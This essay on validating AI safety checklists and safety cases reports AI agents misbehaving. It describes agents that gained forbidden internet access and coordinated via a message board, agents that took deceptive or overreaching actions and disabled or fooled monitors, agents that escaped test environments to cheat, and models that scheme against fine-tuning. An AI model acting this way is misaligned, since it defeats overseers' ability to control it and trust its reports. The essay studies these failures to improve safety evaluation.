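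Some relevant evidence was not public. OpenAI says that in late May, before the Index's cut-off, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI could have received a "yes" on an item about whether it monitored its agents, even though the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

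None of the three lists compared earlier, including the Index, has an item on risks from many agents interacting. That omission looks important now, but omissions are easy to find after an incident. For a fair test, someone would have had to write the item down beforehand and score every company on it.

Before the incident, a different kind of evidence had pointed to the danger. METR (2026) reported that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, and that people or agents could disable or fool some of the systems used to monitor the agents. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations.

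METR's August investigation can't show which safeguards failed. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary of the findings that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope. The investigation therefore doesn't prove that any particular item on the Index was scored too generously.

One case also cannot show whether the Index predicts incidents. Suppose only three companies had agents capable of such an attack. If the risk-assessment ranking were worthless, the chance that the first major incident happened at the top-ranked company would be one in three. If the ranking worked, and that company was half as likely to have an incident as each of the others, the chance would be one in five. Someone who had given the ranking a 50% chance of working would lower that to about 38% after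 an incident at the top-ranked company. That is a real drop, but far from a refutation, and the calculation ignores differences in how many agents each company runs.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst. Researchers could then compare ratings with the logs, but the raw counts could mislead them, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them.

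## What would a validated safety checklist require, and would a safety case do better?

Nobody has compared AI checklist scores with the harm that followed, so anyone who trusts a passing score is trusting a chain of reasoning. The psychometrician Michael Kane developed the standard way to check such reasoning. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks test developers to state what they want to conclude from a score, list each inference that leads there, and find evidence for every one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, gives the usual four inferences. Here they are for the sentence "this model passed, so it is safe to deploy":

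| Inference | What has to be true | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the model's behaviour to its mark | The scorers applied a sound rule consistently | Scoring software may misread answers, and people may interpret an item differently |
| Generalisation: from this test to similar tests | Other questions of the same kind would give the same result | The developer may have prepared for these questions |
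| Extrapolation: from tests to real use | The items cover the hazards, and the model behaves in use as it does in tests | Some hazards have no item, and the model may recognise a test |
| Decision: from expected behaviour to release | The remaining risk is acceptable | Often nobody has said how much risk is acceptable |

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) quotes Kane's rule that a chain of reasoning is "only as strong as its weakest link". For most AI checklists, the weakest link is probably extrapolation from test results to real use. A team that can run only one more study should therefore observe the model in actual use rather than hire a third scorer.

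Reynolds adds that two sound studies may not form a chain. Outside testers might examine a model without internet access in March, and a hospital might run a trial in June of a product combining that model with patient records. Both results could be right, but the March test would provide little evidence about the June product. Reynolds suggests checking whether two studies match in the system, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Skipping this check has already misled customers. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations", or invented information, on the basis of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

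The decision to certify an AI model needs its own justification. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that psychometricians have wrongly used the word "validity" for two questions: what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Testers can answer what a model's score means, but whether it justifies certification depends on how much risk the public should bear, and testers have no special authority on that.

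A version of the sentence that evidence could support might read:

> Between 3 and 14 March, two outside teams made 300 attempts to get version 4.1 of the model, with its filters on, to help with a cyberattack. None succeeded. The teams did not test for fraud, loss of privacy or problems between several AI agents. This result expires on 14 September, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its filters or its tools.

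If the 300 attempts were a random sample of what attackers would try, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts. Real attackers also keep using whatever works. The decision belongs in a separate statement, in which a named person explains why this evidence is enough for this release and accepts the remaining risk. Broader conclusions require more evidence, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains.

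### A study that could validate a checklist

New AI checklists often start with very little validation. Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026), in *The PALLI-AI Framework*, present 22 items for AI tools in end-of-life care. One of them drafted the items and the other two reviewed them, without a formal vote or input from patients, carers or developers. They disclose this and call the list a starting point. They also grade the evidence behind each item, as other checklist teams should, and only three of the 22 items have support from controlled studies.

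The table sets out a fuller study. The design is original and untested, and its numbers are judgments that other researchers could reasonably change.

| Stage | Method | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Three pages on the harms, systems, users and decision in question | Give a reason for every exclusion |
| Panels | Two panels of 20 voters and five reserves, one recruited by nomination and the other by open call and lottery | At most four voters per panel from AI developers and four from testing firms |
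| Hazards | Each panelist lists hazards alone, before seeing any list | If the overlap suggests that both panels missed over a tenth of the hazards, interview ten more people |
| Relevance | Panelists rate 50 real items and ten irrelevant ones as essential, useful or unnecessary | Keep an item if at least 15 of 20 in each panel call it essential |
| Leniency | The organisers count the votes for the ten irrelevant items | Discard a panel's ratings if two or more of these items pass |
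| Coverage | Panelists separately rate how well the surviving items cover each hazard | Write new items unless at least 15 of 20 in each panel answer "mostly" or "fully" |
| Subgroups | The organisers publish votes for every group of five or more | Review any item that fewer than half of a group call essential |
| Scoring | Two people independently score 30 past releases, with developers' names removed | Reword items with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.80 |
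| Incidents | An outsider matches each serious new incident to the items | Add an item for each unmatched incident, and withdraw the list if over a fifth are unmatched |
| Expiry | Every result carries a date | Six months, or any change to the model, its safeguards or its tools |

The organisers would register all these rules publicly before recruiting anyone. Half of each panel would have technical knowledge of AI or security, and half would be people affected by the consequences, such as nurses and teachers. Panelists would exchange written reasons before voting but would never see vote counts, so they could learn from one another without feeling pressure to vote with the majority.

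The exact cut-off for Lawshe's test is 15 votes out of 20. Requiring this from both panels is strict, because an item that 80% of all suitable experts consider essential has only a 65% chance of passing in both. If 90% consider it essential, the chance is 98%. An item that passes in only one panel should therefore go to a review, in which the organisers publish the arguments on both sides, rather than being discarded immediately.

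The definition matters most, because the panels judge everything else against it. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, show how a definition can be used to measure coverage. They drafted a definition for a test of chatbots that help school social workers, and six social workers revised it until they agreed. It lists the people who should appear in the test questions, such as children, teachers and guardians. The team could then calculate the share of expected groups that had enough questions. If 18 of 24 groups had enough and six had none, coverage would be about 0.75. A group missing from the definition would not lower the score, so the panels should list hazards before the organisers finish the blueprint.

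If each panelist and reserve gave ten hours, the study would take 500 hours of their time, or about three months of full-time work for one person, plus the organisers' and scorers' work. That is a reasonable amount of work for a list that decides whether companies may release their models.

Even a successful study would show only that the items belong on the checklist, cover known hazards and produce consistent scores. Evidence that passing systems cause less harm would take longer to collect. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into steps, such as the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage results, and estimate how AI changes each one. A forecast that AI will multiply damage by ten is easier to check against the next year's losses than a forecast of "significantly" more damage.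 However, they warn that there is still little data on harm directly linked to AI.

### Arguing from one system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also use it for cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

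The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim and splits it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In their invented example, one supporting claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring finds the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and executives shut the model down within one more. It also assumes there are no delays between these steps, which is easy to overlook.

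Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. A defeater may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence is reliable but does not support the claim. In the example, the developer has successfully tested its shutdown procedure, but there is evidence that staff would not follow it under pressure. A checklist might require only that the developer have a shutdown procedure, in which case it would miss this problem.

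A good safety case can therefore address the hazards specific to a system, and critics can see exactly which step of the argument to dispute. It also includes the extrapolation from tests to real use, which a checklist usually leaves to the reader.

Feakins and colleagues think that most AI safety cases fall short of the practice they borrow from other industries, where engineers identify hazards early, change the design in response, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written arguments for the moment of release, which amount to the claim that nobody found a serious problem with the finished model. An aircraft is safe because of decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI developers can't predict a model's behaviour from its design as an aircraft engineer can, which is a reason for less confidence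 in the finished model.

The most detailed public review of an AI safety case found several gaps. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company said a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them. Barrett, the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and four others reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

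The reviewers praised the company for publishing an unusually clear argument, but found that it didn't define "severe harm" or say whether "the model" included tools and memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also disputed the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, citing a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone acting stealthily. Their other example is weaker. Bad trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, which is below the $1 billion in losses that they set as severe.

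They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Most checklists have the same weakness in the inference from test results to real use.

### Confidence and the choice of experts

Decision-makers naturally want to know how likely a safety case is to be right. If all its parts must hold, and they are independent, the overall probability is the product of their probabilities. Barrett and colleagues calculated what this means for the seven-day claim, which has seven components. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needs

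0.95^(1/7) = 0.993

or 99.3%. With 30 components, each would need 99.8%. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a prediction about what executives will do in a crisis.

The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because writing down an assumption that everyone had silently made adds a component and lowers the total, even though the argument has improved. The content validity index has a similar fault, since adding items for missing hazards can lower it. Barrett and colleagues therefore see the numbers as more useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points than for measuring safety. Practitioners were more sceptical in a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, where only one of 19 had a positive view of putting numbers on confidence and 13 had a negative one.

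Car and aircraft engineers can follow standards that specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. As Barrett and colleagues note, frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough checking.

Safety cases also depend, as checklists do, on who the experts are. The developer, which wants to release the product, chooses the claim, the evidence and often the reviewers. Google DeepMind, for instance, cited "expert consensus" that a model would need situational awareness to cause severe harm, but reviewers of its safety case found only two sources for this and thought the sources supported a weaker claim. Reviewers have preferences too. Bloomfield helped create the method that the review team used, so some of the faults the team lists are departures from a notation that Google DeepMind may not have tried to follow.

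Barrett and colleagues propose appointing critics to find flaws in the safety argument, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of the prosecution and defence largely cancel out. This can work. For example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. But the comparison holds only if both sides see the evidence, and outside reviewers of AI usually see only what the developer shows them. The biases also won't cancel if both sides trained in the same small field and overlook the same hazard.

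Even so, outside reviewers have challenged safety cases as well as approved them. In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, after examining a case that covered nine ways it could happen. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Such review is still optional. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that oversees Anthropic had not requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, though it could have. The August report also left cyberattacks out of its main threats, so a safety case can have the same gaps in coverage as a checklist.

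### Language models as panelists

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play 40 kinds of expert and revise their forecasts over several rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities better matched how often events happened. However, a forecaster who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones can still be perfectly calibrated by giving every question the average rate at which the events happen.

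Fifty copies of one model also provide much less information than 50 independent experts. If their errors correlate at 0.9, they are equivalent to 1.1 independent panelists. The panel's estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the whole process ten times, but this shows only that the model is consistent.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, Khan and Prithula had Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek rate how strongly regulators of AI in education should protect six things, such as students, data and institutions. By the second round, the models gave identical scores for four of the six and differed by half a point on the other two.

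The published first-round scores are nearly as close, but one model's scores seem to be in the wrong columns. Its later explanation of its changes lists different starting scores for five of the six, and its first-round explanations fit those scores better. If the columns are wrong, the models initially disagreed by up to two points on a scale from 5 to 10, and this model then moved towards the others on all five. Khan and Prithula present the result as convergence, but it could equally be conformity. They recommend the method only as a complement to human experts.

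The best results come from medicine. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, had Gemini answer questions that expert panels had already settled, and its answers fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions. They also matched the majority view of six sleep specialists on 19 of 20 items. The researchers told Gemini to use only evidence from before each panel met, but it may have learned the panels' published conclusions in training, and the 20 sleep items came from one of those panels.

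Gemini agreed with the sleep specialists on all but one item, but its reasons were narrower. The specialists considered their experience with patients, what was practical and how treatment should change over time, and Gemini's reasons included none of these. On the item where they disagreed, Gemini endorsed a newer class of sleeping pill without the specialists' caution about long-term data. An AI safety panel needs practical knowledge like the specialists'. For example, a nurse may know how colleagues get around a safeguard, which a model may miss if its only source is the manual.

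Using AI models to help build a checklist that will certify AI models is also circular. Barrett and colleagues' panel rated seven of eight possible flaws in a safety case as 62 to 73% likely. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, the extra training that testers can use to bring out a model's hidden abilities. That may have been a sensible estimate, but asking the same model again could not confirm it. A model that shares a blind spot with the model under test will not produce an item that exposes it, and a developer's model might be biased towards items that the developer's other products pass.

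Murray and colleagues use models as estimators only after comparing them with human experts. This is a good precaution, but a model can match the experts by making the same mistakes. For checklists, models are most useful for suggesting hazards after the human panelists have finished their own lists, and organisers should not count the models' votes. Before using a model this way, organisers could delete five known hazards from a list and check how many it finds.

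### Why a simple list may still be the better tool

Safety cases take a lot of work to check. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the Google DeepMind review, which adds up to four months of full-time work for one round of comments. A hospital choosing between ten chatbots can't do that, but it can ask all ten suppliers the same 20 questions in a week and compare the answers. Safety cases would be harder to compare, because each supplier would argue for a different claim in a different way.

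A fixed checklist also makes it harder for a developer to avoid a requirement. In a safety case, a developer can argue that its model doesn't need outside testing, and may succeed if the argument is persuasive. If a checklist requires outside testing, the model must be tested whatever the developer argues. This rigidity protects the public when a company is in a hurry, though it is a nuisance when an item doesn't suit the system.

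Checklists can also improve safety cases. Much of what the reviewers found missing from Google DeepMind's safety case was basic: a definition of the harm, descriptions of the system and where it would run, and an expiry date. A short checklist would have revealed these gaps in an afternoon. The reviewers say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

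A minimum standard works best when people treat a fail as much more informative than a pass. Suppose that half of all systems are safe enough to release, and that 90% of those pass a checklist, along with 60% of the others. A system that passes has a 60% chance of being safe enough, only slightly above the original 50%, while one that fails has a 20% chance. A regulator could reasonably block the failing system on this evidence, but would need to know much more before approving the passing one.

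The extra work of a safety case makes most sense where a mistake could do the most damage. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for audits, with their lowest assurance level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and a higher one for the companies closest to the state of the art. They warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". This is more likely if companies that need a deeper review can stop at the minimum.
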